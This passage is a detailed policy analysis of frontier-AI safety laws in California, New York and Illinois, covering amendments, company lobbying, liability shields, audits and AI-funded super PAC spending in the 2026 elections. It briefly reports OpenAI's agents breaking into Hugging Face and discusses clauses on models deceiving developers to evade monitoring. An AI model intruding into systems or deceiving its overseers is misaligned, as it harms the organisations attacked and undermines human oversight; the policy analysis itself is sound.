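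On 27 August, Wiener said he was negotiating with opponents in the technology industry, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Lawmakers Hope AI Bill Can Pass Muster With Newsom* (2025). The amendments of 5 September removed the audits. Wiener's spokesman, Erik Mebust, told San Francisco Public Press that the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics had taken part in the discussions behind the changes. Anthropic had given technical assistance, and Wiener had held talks with TechNet. When the newspaper asked who had requested particular edits, Wiener's office replied, "Unfortunately we are unable to answer these questions."

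The California Chamber and the Consumer Technology Association publicly objected to the audits, and the CCIA aligned itself with the Chamber's testimony. The committee listed the removal of the audits among the changes that addressed opposition concerns. The record does not show who made that decision, or establish that a particular AI developer asked for it.

Newsom's office may have mattered more than any of them. According to CalMatters' transcript of the 11 September committee hearing, Adam Billen of Encode, another co-sponsor, said the final amendments came from negotiations with the governor's administration as well as with stakeholders. Wiener had said in July that, after the veto, he needed to be sure the administration was on board. He could ignore a trade association that was going to oppose the bill anyway, but he needed to keep the governor from vetoing it again.

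The deletion also showed how selectively the opponents used the working group's report. They quoted its warning against thresholds based on a company's size and asked Wiener to follow it more closely, but wanted him to depart from its emphasis on independent evaluation. Verification now consists mostly of the company's own account of how it uses outside evaluators, plus whatever employees are willing to report.

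### Anthropic's support and OpenAI's alternative

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 days before it passed, and its lobbyist spoke for the bill in committee. A year earlier, it had said only that the benefits of a previous bill, SB 1047, "likely" outweighed its costs. Anthropic still preferred federal rules, but wrote that "powerful AI advancements won't wait for consensus in Washington". It favored SB 53's reliance on disclosure over SB 1047's "prescriptive technical mandates".

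Anthropic mainly argued that without a law, competition might lead developers to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes, whereas a law would hold every large company to the same duty. The law was also in Anthropic's interest. The company already published a framework and detailed reports on its models, so the law would be a smaller burden for it than for a rival that did neither. That doesn't make the argument wrong, and a careful company ought to want its competitors to be careful too.

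Anthropic also listed improvements it wanted later. It said that developers should disclose more about their tests and safeguards, that regulators should be able to update the rules, and that the compute threshold might miss some powerful models. The first two changes would reverse concessions that Wiener had just made to the trade associations, so on those points Anthropic wanted a stronger law than most of its industry did. It did not ask for audits to be restored, and it did not make its support conditional on any of the improvements.

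In a letter to Newsom on 12 August, OpenAI (2025) asked California to treat a developer as compliant with state requirements if it had a safety agreement with a federal agency such as CAISI, which tests frontier models by agreement with developers, or had signed a similar framework such as the EU's Code of Practice. Gizmodo noted that the letter did not mention SB 53 by name. OpenAI repeated its warning from the SB 1047 debate about a patchwork of state rules, and added that Chinese companies would probably ignore them. It compared the danger to the effects of California's environmental review law, which has made housing much harder to build.

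OpenAI had a reasonable case for accepting the EU Code as a substitute for SB 53. A company that already gives a regulator a safety framework gains little by writing another for California, although Californians would gain something from being able to read it. The case for accepting an agreement with CAISI was much weaker, because letting the government test a model's national-security capabilities does not require a company to publish a framework, report incidents to California or protect whistleblowers. OpenAI had already signed the Code and committed to work with CAISI, so under its own proposal it could have been exempt from SB 53 on the first day.

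The law contains a narrow version of this idea. The Office of Emergency Services may recognise a federal law, regulation or guidance document as sufficient, but only if it is at least as strict as California's and meant to deal with catastrophic risk. The committee thought this might help lead to a national standard on incident reporting. Neither a company's private agreement with CAISI nor the EU Code qualifies. Like OpenAI, TechNet wanted federal coordination, and it had told the July hearing that incident reporting might work better at national level.

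OpenAI asked the state to spare small companies burdens designed for large ones, and it got what it wanted. The California Chamber, the CCIA and TechNet argued that a small developer could also build a dangerous model, citing DeepSeek of China. The trade groups had the better argument about risk, but while their proposal would have extended the law to more companies, they were also asking the state to weaken its requirements.

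The Transformer article *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* argued that the September amendments made OpenAI's complaints about stifled innovation look even weaker. As amended, the bill did not require audits and applied mainly to companies that could easily afford to comply.

### The companies that said little

Anthropic was the only frontier developer on the committee's September lists of supporters and opponents. Google had taken no public position, according to San Francisco Public Press. Meta had launched a super PAC to resist regulation, but that does not show its position on SB 53.

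Trade associations took public positions instead. TechNet, the CCIA and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed SB 53 unless amended, and the Chamber of Progress opposed it outright, except for CalCompute. The Chamber of Progress argued that the bill made developers plan for speculative misuse and defined catastrophic risk too vaguely. The Chamber of Progress and the Consumer Technology Association also objected to measuring computing power by cost, although the July text counted operations. Gizmodo reported that Amazon, Google and Meta belong to at least one of these two groups.

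In September, Diane Dixon, the committee's vice chair, asked Wiener why the large platforms had taken no position. "I can't speak for them," he replied. The platforms may have left the opposition to their associations or decided they could tolerate the amended bill.

### Did it only codify existing practice?

Anthropic wrote that SB 53 would "formalize practices" that it and many other frontier companies already followed. Wiener similarly told the committee that the companies had all committed to take safety steps. This is mostly true of the leading developers' safety frameworks and model reports, but less true of the rest of the industry, and some of the law's duties had no voluntary equivalent.

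xAI's release of Grok 4 without the promised safety documentation shows how much a legal duty can add even where a practice exists. Assuming that a comparable model passed the compute threshold, releasing it without a transparency report would now break the law. A framework stripped of its capability thresholds, as xAI's was, would also be hard to defend, because the law requires a large developer to describe how it defines and assesses them.

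The reports on internal use are a larger addition. A company can use a powerful model in its own research for months before selling it, and the committee noted that some of the most serious risks may emerge during that period. A report published on the day of release comes too late for those risks. The state now receives summaries before release, but it cannot demand the redacted parts of a company's published documents, which SB 1047 would have allowed.

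SB 53 also changed whistleblower protection. Existing labour law, which the trade groups argued was enough, mainly protects people who report illegal conduct. Before SB 53, a company that released a model in breach of its own safety policy might have broken no law, so an employee who reported it might have had no protection. A large developer that departs from its framework now violates a statute, and safety staff who report the violation are protected. The protection does not cover contractors, including outside testers who may be among the first to find a problem.

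The law is weakest on what a framework has to contain. It requires a large developer to describe its approach to each topic but sets no minimum standard for that approach. The company can also lower its own standard later, if it publishes the change and gives a reason within 30 days. It could remove a pledge to pause, like the one Anthropic dropped in February 2026, in this way. Anthropic had hoped that SB 53 would stop competition from eroding safety programmes, but the law can only stop companies from eroding them secretly.

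### What the law has made visible

The frameworks and transparency reports are public, but California has exempted incident reports and summaries of internal risk from its public records law. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised totals of the incidents it has reviewed, and the Attorney General must do the same for whistleblower reports. During the law's first year, the public therefore had no regular way to find out how many incidents companies had reported, or whether any company had failed to report one.

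In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which is close to what most people would mean by losing control of an AI system. But under SB 53's reporting duty, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The July 2025 text would also have counted damage to property, which might well have covered a break-in like this.

OpenAI might still have had to report the break-in under a different clause. That clause covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. It is debatable whether the agents' conduct met all of those conditions. A company that wanted to avoid reporting could decide for itself that the conditions were not met, and the state might never learn of that decision.

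Enforcement also needs staff. When an earlier version of the bill sent incident reports to the Attorney General, the state's Department of Justice estimated that its part of the work would take eight people and about $2 million a year, and said it could not do this without new funding. The legislature later moved the incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services, but enforcement still requires someone who can compare a company's framework with what the company did and recognise a violation. The audits cut from the bill would have given the Attorney General a summary of that comparison every year, at the developer's expense.

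## New York's RAISE Act and the election campaign against its sponsor

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, a bill on frontier models, in June 2025, three months before California passed SB 53. Assemblymember Alex Bores wrote the bill, and Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored it in the Senate. Gounardes (2025) announced the Senate's vote on 12 June in *Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*.

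Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on 19 December only after legislators agreed to replace its whole text in the new year. They introduced the replacement on 6 January 2026 and finished passing it on 11 March, and Hochul signed it on 27 March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). By then, Bores was running for Congress, and a super PAC funded by AI investors was spending millions of dollars to defeat him.

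### The bill in June and the deal in December

The table compares the version that the New York State Legislature passed, the *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), with the replacement it agreed with Hochul, the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

| Provision | Passed in June 2025 | Agreed with Hochul |
|---|---|---|
| Models | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs, plus some smaller models trained on the output of such a model | More than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning |
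| Companies with the main duties | More than $100 million spent on computing to train frontier models | Annual revenue above $500 million |
| Harm | At least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 people, or more than $1 billion |
| Dangerous models | No release if it creates an "unreasonable risk of critical harm" | No such ban |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours, or 24 if death or serious injury is imminent |
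| Theft of model weights | An incident if it shows an increased risk of critical harm | An incident only if someone is killed or hurt |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Oversight | Attorney General and the state's emergency services division | New office in the Department of Financial Services, with the Attorney General suing for penalties |
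| Start | 90 days after becoming law | 1 January 2027 |

The most important provision removed from the bill was the ban on releasing dangerous models. Under the June bill, the Attorney General could have asked a court to stop a release that posed an unreasonable risk. The ban also covered some internal uses, because the bill defined "deploy" to include using a model for anything except development, testing or legal compliance. The final law requires a large developer to follow its own safety framework but allows a risky release if the framework permits it.

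The 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents survived, compared with the 15 days that California allows. In her signing memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), Hochul described the 72 hours as running from the company's determination that an incident had occurred. A company could have delayed its report by delaying that determination. The replacement text prevents this by also starting the 72 hours when the company learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred.

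However, the law now covers far fewer incidents. The June bill counted it as an incident when a model was "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", if this showed an increased risk of critical harm. That would probably have covered the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The final law uses California's narrower definition, which might not cover them. The final law also starts later. The June bill would have taken effect 90 days after Hochul's signature, on 19 March 2026, four months before the break-in.

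New York went further than California in some respects. It requires a large developer to describe "in detail" how it handles each topic in its framework, while California requires only a description of its approach. Under New York's law, the developer also needs the new office's agreement to report on the risks of internal use less often than every three months.

To develop or operate a frontier model in New York, large developers must also file a statement with the office every two years, naming their main owners and a contact for the state. This is a registration rather than a licence, because the statement does not have to show that the company's models are safe. The companies together pay the office's costs, which addresses the funding problem that California left unresolved.

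### What the industry got

Hochul proposed scaling the bill back after lobbying by the technology industry, according to *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety* (Ha, 2025). That sequence suggests the lobbying mattered but does not show which company or association asked for which change.

Much of the new text came from California, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Trade associations had already spent the summer of 2025 trying to soften the California bill, so New York also adopted several concessions that Wiener had made. These let a company use an existing model card as its transparency report, correct an incident report later, and avoid a penalty for a false statement that was reasonable and made in good faith.

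There were also good reasons to copy California. A developer can write one framework for both states, which partly answers OpenAI's complaint, made in California, about a patchwork of state laws. Hochul could also point to a law that another large state had enacted, at a time when the White House was trying to discourage such laws. According to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, hers was the first major state AI bill to pass after President Trump's executive order against them.

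The industry did not get everything it wanted. The California trade groups had objected to rules based on a company's size, but New York replaced a test based on computing costs with one based on revenue. The groups had also wanted more time to investigate incidents, but New York gave companies less time than California had. The registration requirement and the fees were new burdens.

Before Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act, the Consumer Technology Association had complained about the bill in its letter against California's SB 53, and Andreessen Horowitz had begun funding a super PAC. OpenAI had asked California to accept federal or European commitments in place of the state's own requirements. New York's final law accepts a federal rule in place of its own only for incident reporting, and only if the federal rule is about as strict or stricter.

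By September 2026, OpenAI had changed its approach to the states. Its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, was describing the industry's turn to state lawmaking as "reverse federalism", according to Stan's *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue* (2026). OpenAI had also asked California to toughen a state law it once fought and was calling for mandatory federal rules. Stan argues that OpenAI consistently wanted to help write the rules, wherever legislators made them. This fits the company's conduct, but OpenAI might have acted the same way if it had become more worried about its own models.

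Anthropic wrote in July 2026 that it had supported new transparency laws in several states, without naming New York's. But it also said that "transparency alone is insufficient" and that governments should be able to slow or block the release of models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe (Anthropic, 2026). On that point, its position was closer to the bill New York's legislature passed than to the law Hochul signed.

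### Leading the Future

The super PAC that opposed Bores, Leading the Future, was set up in August 2025. Its *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), filed with the Federal Election Commission, shows that it had received $50.3 million by the end of 2025. Andreessen Horowitz gave $25 million on 22 August. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna gave $12.5 million each on 12 September. The AI search company Perplexity gave $100,000, and the rest was interest. The filing also attributes $12.5 million each to Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, but this is their firm's gift divided between them.

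The group publicly claimed much more, saying its network had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, according to *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026). That figure probably included pledges. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) found $125 million in FEC records, so the money had largely arrived by November 2026.

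Leading the Future passes most of its money to other committees. Koltai found that it had paid out about $52 million, including $20 million to Think Big, which targets Democratic voters, and $20 million to American Mission, which targets Republicans. The network copied this arrangement from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which supported friendly candidates in both parties and opposed hostile ones in 2024.

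Its stated aim is a single national standard. Zac Moffatt, one of its two leaders, said it supported candidates "who understand the need for a national regulatory framework on AI", according to Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins*. The network's nonprofit arm, Build American AI, opposed state regulation and urged Congress to adopt a White House plan to preempt state AI laws, according to Common Dreams' *Watchdog's Online Tracker Shows Which Candidates Are Being Showered*.

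### The race in New York's 12th district

Bores was running in Manhattan for the seat of Jerry Nadler, a retiring Democrat. Leading the Future named Bores as its first target. Think Big spent more than $8 million to defeat him, according to FEC records reviewed for Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026).

A rival network, Public First, spent even more to support Bores. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, counted $21.3 million spent on the race by the two networks between them. HR NEWS reports a split of roughly $13.2 million for him and $8.2 million against.

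Bores lost the Democratic primary on 23 June. With 85% of the votes counted, he had 35% and Micah Lasher, another member of the state Assembly, had 39.1%. Leading the Future could claim a win, but Lasher also had endorsements from Hochul, Nadler and the former mayor Michael Bloomberg, and a super PAC backed by Bloomberg had spent $10 million supporting him. Together, that super PAC and Leading the Future spent about $18 million to defeat Bores or elect Lasher, compared with Public First's $13 million.

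Many observers thought the attacks had helped Bores, because they let him run as the candidate the AI industry feared. He told Sledge that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI". The primary's four-point margin was small enough that either side's money could have affected the result, but there is no way to test whether it did.

The race had a clearer effect on donors. Public First Action, the nonprofit behind Public First, had raised more than $80 million by 30 June, including $20 million in the previous ten days, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Its organisers attributed the donations to a backlash against the industry's spending.

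After an outcry from OpenAI employees over the Bores race, Greg Brockman withdrew a planned gift of another $25 million to Leading the Future, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. The investor Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic funder, said he would not give again.

### Anthropic's donations to Public First Action

Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, lead Public First. Anthropic (2026) gave Public First Action $20 million in February and listed the policies it hoped to promote, including transparency for frontier developers, export controls on chips, and rules on AI-enabled biological weapons and cyberattacks. The group would also oppose preemption of state laws "unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards". Anthropic gave another $20 million on 21 July, four weeks after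 Bores lost.

Anthropic said in July that neither gift could be used to influence an election. In its February announcement, it had referred to "public education about AI" but had not mentioned this restriction, and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) described the gift as election money.

The restriction limits Anthropic's effect on elections less than it seems to. Koltai found that Public First Action had passed $24.3 million to its three super PACs. The group had raised more than $60 million from other donors by the end of June, so it could have funded these transfers without Anthropic's money. But each dollar Anthropic gave for education freed another donor's dollar for elections, so Anthropic may have increased the amount available for campaigns while keeping to its condition.

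Axios's figures put Anthropic's share of Public First Action's funding at about a quarter in June and at most about 40% after a second gift in July. Scripps News reported that half of the group's $80 million came from Anthropic, but this appears to combine the June total with the July gift. Public First Action campaigns for transparency but does not have to name its donors, so the public cannot readily check where the rest of its money came from.

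### Company money and personal money

Brockman's donations show why a company's position should be distinguished from its executives' political spending. Leading the Future's filing lists him as an individual donor employed by OpenAI, and does not list OpenAI itself as a donor. In September 2026, OpenAI was asking for mandatory federal rules and working with state legislatures, while the super PAC its president had helped fund was supporting opponents of state regulation.

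The donations are also relevant to OpenAI. Brockman helps to run the company and would benefit if lighter rules increased its value. A legislator deciding whether to sponsor an audit bill may not care whether Brockman or OpenAI would pay for the attack ads. OpenAI's employees evidently thought his donations reflected on the company. The donations are good evidence of what Brockman wanted and of the pressure legislators faced, but OpenAI's letters and proposals are better evidence of what the company wanted.

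The same distinction applies to Anthropic. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave $1 million to Public First's super PAC network, according to Sledge, and his donation did not carry the restriction Anthropic had placed on its own. In his case, the personal and corporate donations supported the same side.

Andreessen Horowitz and Perplexity gave to Leading the Future as companies, so their donations are better evidence of their positions than Brockman's donation is of OpenAI's. Meta launched its own super PAC in 2025 to resist AI regulation. This is fairly direct evidence of Meta's general attitude, though it does not show which clauses of a particular bill Meta would accept.

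Personal donations also make it hard to say how much "AI money" there was. Elon Musk, who owns xAI, spent more than $445 million on the elections, about four times as much as the two AI networks together. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) puts Andreessen and Horowitz's donations at $116 million and the Brockmans' at $50 million, mostly for Republicans. Not all of this money should be counted as lobbying on AI safety law, because these donors have interests well beyond it.

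### The primaries and the November midterms

Public First says it spent more than $63 million on the midterms, while NDTV Profit puts Leading the Future's spending at $54 million or more. FEC records of direct spending on candidates suggest that Leading the Future spent more. Sledge counted $50.7 million from both networks in the primaries. Leading the Future spent $27.4 million of that, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*, which leaves about $23 million for Public First. By 26 October, Leading the Future had added $7.4 million for the general election and Public First $1.1 million, HR NEWS reported. Those figures bring the totals to about $35 million for Leading the Future and $24 million for Public First. Public First's own figure presumably also includes its nonprofit's advertising on AI policy and any late spending.

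By these figures, Public First put more than half of its direct primary spending into supporting Bores, who lost, and Leading the Future put about 30% of its own into opposing him. The table gives results for some other races, with amounts from Common Dreams, Miller and colleagues, and UA.News.

| Candidate | Supported by | Amount | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melissa Bean (Democrat, Illinois) | Leading the Future | over $1.1 million | Won primary |
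| Valerie Foushee (Democrat, North Carolina) | Public First | over $1.6 million | Won primary |
| Scott Wiener (Democrat, California) | Public First | $3 million, through another committee | Won seat |
| Manny Rutinel (Democrat, Colorado) | Public First | – | Won seat |
| Jared Moskowitz (Democrat, Florida) | Leading the Future | over $300,000 | Won seat |
| Darline Graham (Republican, South Carolina) | Leading the Future and a linked committee | $4.8 million | Lost seat |
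| Laurie Buckhout (Republican, North Carolina) | Leading the Future | over $500,000 | Won primary, lost in November |
| Aaron Flint (Republican, Montana) | Leading the Future | over $500,000 | Lost in November |

Leading the Future did well in the spring. In Texas it spent $1.4 million on four Republicans, all of whom won their primaries or reached a runoff, according to Fox News. After the Bores race, both networks largely stopped spending directly on candidates. Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general-election races. The campaign-finance experts he interviewed thought the groups had realised how unpopular AI had become.

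South Carolina was the main exception. Building the Future, a new super PAC linked to Leading the Future, joined the race in its final weeks. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) shows that the PAC spent $2.51 million on Graham but had reported no income through September.

Of the 48 congressional candidates Leading the Future supported, 41 won in November, according to NDTV Profit, with two races still undecided when it published. Ten of Public First's 17 candidates won. The winners included Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047 and SB 53, and Rutinel, who worked on Colorado's AI law.

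### What the money can be shown to have done

Leading the Future's 85% success rate is a poor measure of its influence because it chose many candidates in safe seats who would have won anyway. Public First's lower rate of 59% does not show that its money was less effective. The defeats of Graham, Buckhout and Flint are also hard to interpret because Democrats won across the country and would probably have beaten some of these candidates regardless of who paid for advertising.

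The results are also weak evidence of what voters think of catastrophic-risk rules. Koltai analysed more than 300 online video advertising campaigns, and none of the advertisements used as examples in the analysis mentioned AI. Leading the Future's network promoted one candidate in Utah for fighting "MAGA", Trump's political movement, and another in Texas as a "MAGA warrior". Public First's committees also praised or criticised Trump depending on the audience.

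An exit poll for NBC found that more than half of voters considered AI and data centres an important factor in their choice, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). But some of those voters may have been angry about a data centre's effect on electricity bills and had no opinion on incident reporting.

A candidate's funding also cannot predict how they will vote. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of the main beneficiaries of Leading the Future's money, called for federal "guardrails" after winning. In Florida, the group spent more than $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor, but he endorsed state AI regulation.

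Bores lost six months after Hochul reached a deal on the RAISE Act and three months after she signed the final text, so his defeat cannot have shaped the law. Leading the Future already had $50 million while she was negotiating, and she may have noticed, but there is no evidence that the money affected her decision.

If the money has had a large effect on safety law, it has probably done so by influencing legislators who were never targeted. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of large technology companies, said Leading the Future wanted to frighten other legislators out of "sticking their necks out on AI safety", according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. There is no record when a politician quietly drops a bill for this reason. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, instead expects that members of Congress will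 now fear voters more than the industry's money.

Even modest goodwill could still help Leading the Future. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out after the election that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. Public First therefore has to help build a broad majority for any new federal safeguards, while opponents need only 41 senators to block them.

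## Audit and liability bills in the states in 2026

California's legislature took third-party audits out of SB 53 before passing it in 2025. In spring 2026, Illinois considered SB 3444, which would have protected developers from lawsuits over catastrophes if they published safety documents. OpenAI backed the bill in April, but it never reached a vote. In May, OpenAI also backed Illinois's SB 315, which requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026.

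### A shield against lawsuits

Illinois Senator Bill Cunningham filed SB 3444 in February and presented it on 9 April to a subcommittee he chaired. Cutinello (2026) described the bill as "an initiative of OpenAI" in *Illinois Senate subcommittee holds hearing on legislation to regulate AI*.

The bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, dealt with "critical harm". This meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model that did something criminal with no meaningful human involvement. A developer could not be held liable for such harm if it met three conditions:

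- it had not caused the harm "intentionally or recklessly";
- it had published a safety protocol and followed it before releasing the model;
- it had published a transparency report at the time of release.

A developer that already had a similar protocol could instead qualify by accepting the EU's Code of Practice or by agreeing to let a federal agency test its models. OpenAI had asked California for much the same arrangement in August 2025, which supports Cutinello's account of where the bill came from.

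These conditions were easy to meet. The protocol needed only a "high-level summary" of the developer's tests, thresholds and safeguards, and the developer could redact anything proprietary. Nobody outside the company had to check it. The developer had to follow the protocol only until release, so it would have kept its immunity despite careless monitoring afterwards, unless it was reckless. Another clause treated a developer as compliant if it obeyed a similar law in another state, so a company that complied with SB 53 could arguably have claimed immunity in Illinois without publishing anything new.

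The liability shield also removed the threat of a lawsuit only for the worst disasters. People injured by a developer's negligence could sue under ordinary law if there were 99 of them, but not if there were 100.

Two law professors criticised the bill in Munis (2026), *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*. Anat Lior of Drexel University said that a company's state of mind typically doesn't matter when it does something highly dangerous, and that intent would be very hard to prove in an AI case. Gabriel Weil of Touro University, who has worked with legislators on bills to increase developers' liability, called the approach "pretty indefensible".

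### Who pays for a catastrophe

Suppose a terrorist with no money uses a model to make a chemical weapon. The attack kills or seriously injures 150 people and causes $5 billion in losses. The developer had published its safety protocol and followed it, but had missed a weakness in its safeguards that a reasonably careful company would have fixed. The developer was negligent but not reckless, because it did not knowingly ignore the danger.

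Under ordinary negligence law, the victims have to prove that the developer owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach contributed to the attack. If they succeed and the court holds the developer responsible for the whole loss, the developer pays $5 billion. Under SB 3444, it pays nothing. With a $500 million cap on damages, which neither Illinois bill contained, the victims recover a tenth of their losses.

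The choice of rule also affects how much the developer spends on safety before an attack. Suppose the weakness created a 0.5% chance of this attack and fixing it would have cost $20 million. The expected harm is 0.5% of $5 billion, or $25 million, so the fix is worth making. The table shows whether the developer has a financial reason to make it.

| Rule | Developer pays | Victims, insurers and taxpayers bear | Developer's expected saving from a $20 million fix |
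|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence, if the victims win | $5 billion | Nothing | $25 million |
| Safe harbour, as in SB 3444 | Nothing | $5 billion | Nothing |
| Damages cap of $500 million | $500 million | $4.5 billion | $2.5 million |

Only negligence law gives the company a financial reason to fix the weakness, and it may not do so reliably. If the victims had a 50% chance of proving their case, the expected saving from the fix would fall to $12.5 million, and a company that considered only its finances would not fix the weakness. This is a good reason to add audits or other preventive duties to negligence law, but not to remove liability.

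*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a safe harbour that is easier to justify than the one in SB 3444. Governments would authorise private bodies to check whether developers meet a heightened standard of care. Developers that chose to take part would be protected from tort liability (the duty to compensate people for injury or damage) when customers misused their models.

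A certified developer would probably avoid paying in the chemical weapon example too, since the terrorist was a customer. But in return, the public would have had an outside body with a chance to find the weakness. Ball's protection is also narrower because it covers misuse by customers, while SB 3444, the Illinois bill, would also have covered disasters a model caused on its own.

Other industry groups opposed liability in more general terms. At the April hearing, Bethany Abbate of the Software and Information Industry Association objected to a separate bill that would have defined AI as a product. She argued that liability for the ideas an AI system produces would violate the First Amendment. That argument has little bearing on an AI agent that breaks into a hospital's computers, though it may be fair when applied to a chatbot's opinions.

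### OpenAI disowns the shield

In April, OpenAI told Wired that it supported SB 3444's approach because the approach reduced the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology. Anthropic came out against the bill a few days later. Cesar Fernandez, who runs Anthropic's work with state and local governments, told Munis that transparency laws should not provide "a get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability".

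Anthropic supported SB 3261 instead. That bill combined public safety plans and incident reporting with rules to protect children, and it would have made developers liable if a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress.

By mid-May OpenAI had changed its position. Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI wrote in testimony quoted by Capitol Fax's *It's just a bill* (2026), "We do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444." She said the company had backed the bill because it would help align state rules with emerging national standards. She added that OpenAI had been "silent" on the safe harbor and that some people had taken this as an endorsement.

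This explanation is hard to accept, because the safe harbour was the main thing SB 3444 did. Developers had to publish a safety protocol, and accept the European code or a federal agreement, only if they wanted the safe harbour. Without it, the bill would have required almost nothing of anyone. OpenAI had supported a bill that offered harmonisation as a way to avoid being sued, even if harmonisation may well have been what it cared about most.

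OpenAI did not explain why it spoke up in May rather than April. Anthropic's opposition had made the bill a public point of contrast between the two companies. Capitol Fax noted in April that the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group that supported stricter rules, said 90% of the Illinois residents it polled opposed exempting AI companies from liability. People rarely favour exempting companies from anything, so the poll is weak evidence of what they thought of this bill, but legislators could see how opponents might describe it in attack advertisements.

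OpenAI also lost little by giving up the shield, because the bill was not advancing. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) records no committee vote before the Senate sent the bill back to its Assignments Committee on 22 May. That step was probably routine and is little evidence of how senators viewed the shield, because the Senate also sent back an earlier safety bill by Senator Mary Edly-Allen on the same day and under the same rule, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3312* (2026).

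### SB 315 and the yearly audit

Edly-Allen got her rules passed by adding them to another bill, SB 315, which had been dormant since 2025. She filed the amendment on 11 May, which left opponents sixteen days to change it before the House voted. The Senate passed the bill 52 to 5 on 21 May and the House passed it 110 to 0 on 27 May, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

Most of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* follows the California and New York laws. It uses their thresholds for computing power and revenue, along with New York's 72-hour reporting deadline and maximum penalties.

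The yearly audit is the main addition. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but large developers do not need a framework or an auditor until a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Audits will still begin two years earlier than under the clause that California dropped.

Unlike SB 3444, SB 315 preserves private citizens' existing rights to sue, so the victims in the chemical weapon example could still bring a negligence claim. It does not create a new private right to sue over violations of the bill.

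The companies and associations took the following positions in public.

| Organisation | SB 3444 | SB 315 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Supported in April, rejected the shield in May | Supported |
| Anthropic | Opposed | Supported, and requested amendments |
| Google and Meta | None reported | None reported |
| TechNet | Warned against separate state laws in general | Objected to the audits |
| American Innovators Network | None reported | Objected to the audits |

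Jeremy Kudon directs the American Innovators Network, which represents start-ups and small AI companies. He called the audits an "expensive requirement" for companies with few or no lawyers, according to *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (Schweikert, 2026). But only companies with more than $500 million in revenue have to hire an auditor, and they can afford lawyers. Kudon also said that $500 million would not be much money as AI grew. He may be right that the law will cover more companies in time, but they will still not be start-ups.

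He had a better point about open models, because Illinois counts the computing power used for a model's original training as well as for later changes. A start-up that adapts a very large open model might therefore count as a frontier developer. It would not need an audit, but it would have to publish basic facts about its model and report serious incidents.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), dated 19 May, dealt with part of this problem. Under it, a model's original developer would not count as the frontier developer of versions that unrelated people made. That would mainly have helped companies that publish their models' weights, and trade groups had asked California for something similar. The bill that the Senate passed two days later did not include the clause. The legislative history does not show who wanted it removed.

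The audit clause improved during those sixteen days. At the first hearing, the Senate's Republican leader, John Curran, complained that nothing in the bill would stop his next-door neighbour from being an auditor. Later amendments set rules on auditors' competence and independence, protected developers' confidential information and moved the main deadline from 2027 to 2028. Schweikert reports that the amendments drew on requests from the state's emergency management agency, the Secure AI Project, Anthropic and Senate Republicans. She does not say who asked for which change, so Anthropic may have wanted the stricter rules on auditors, the later deadline, both or neither.

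TechNet still objected to the bill. Its representative, Ninia Linero, said it would have private firms make "highly subjective determinations" about safety without national standards or certifications. The CCIA objected too. These complaints were harder to press because OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies that would have to undergo the audits, said they supported the bill.

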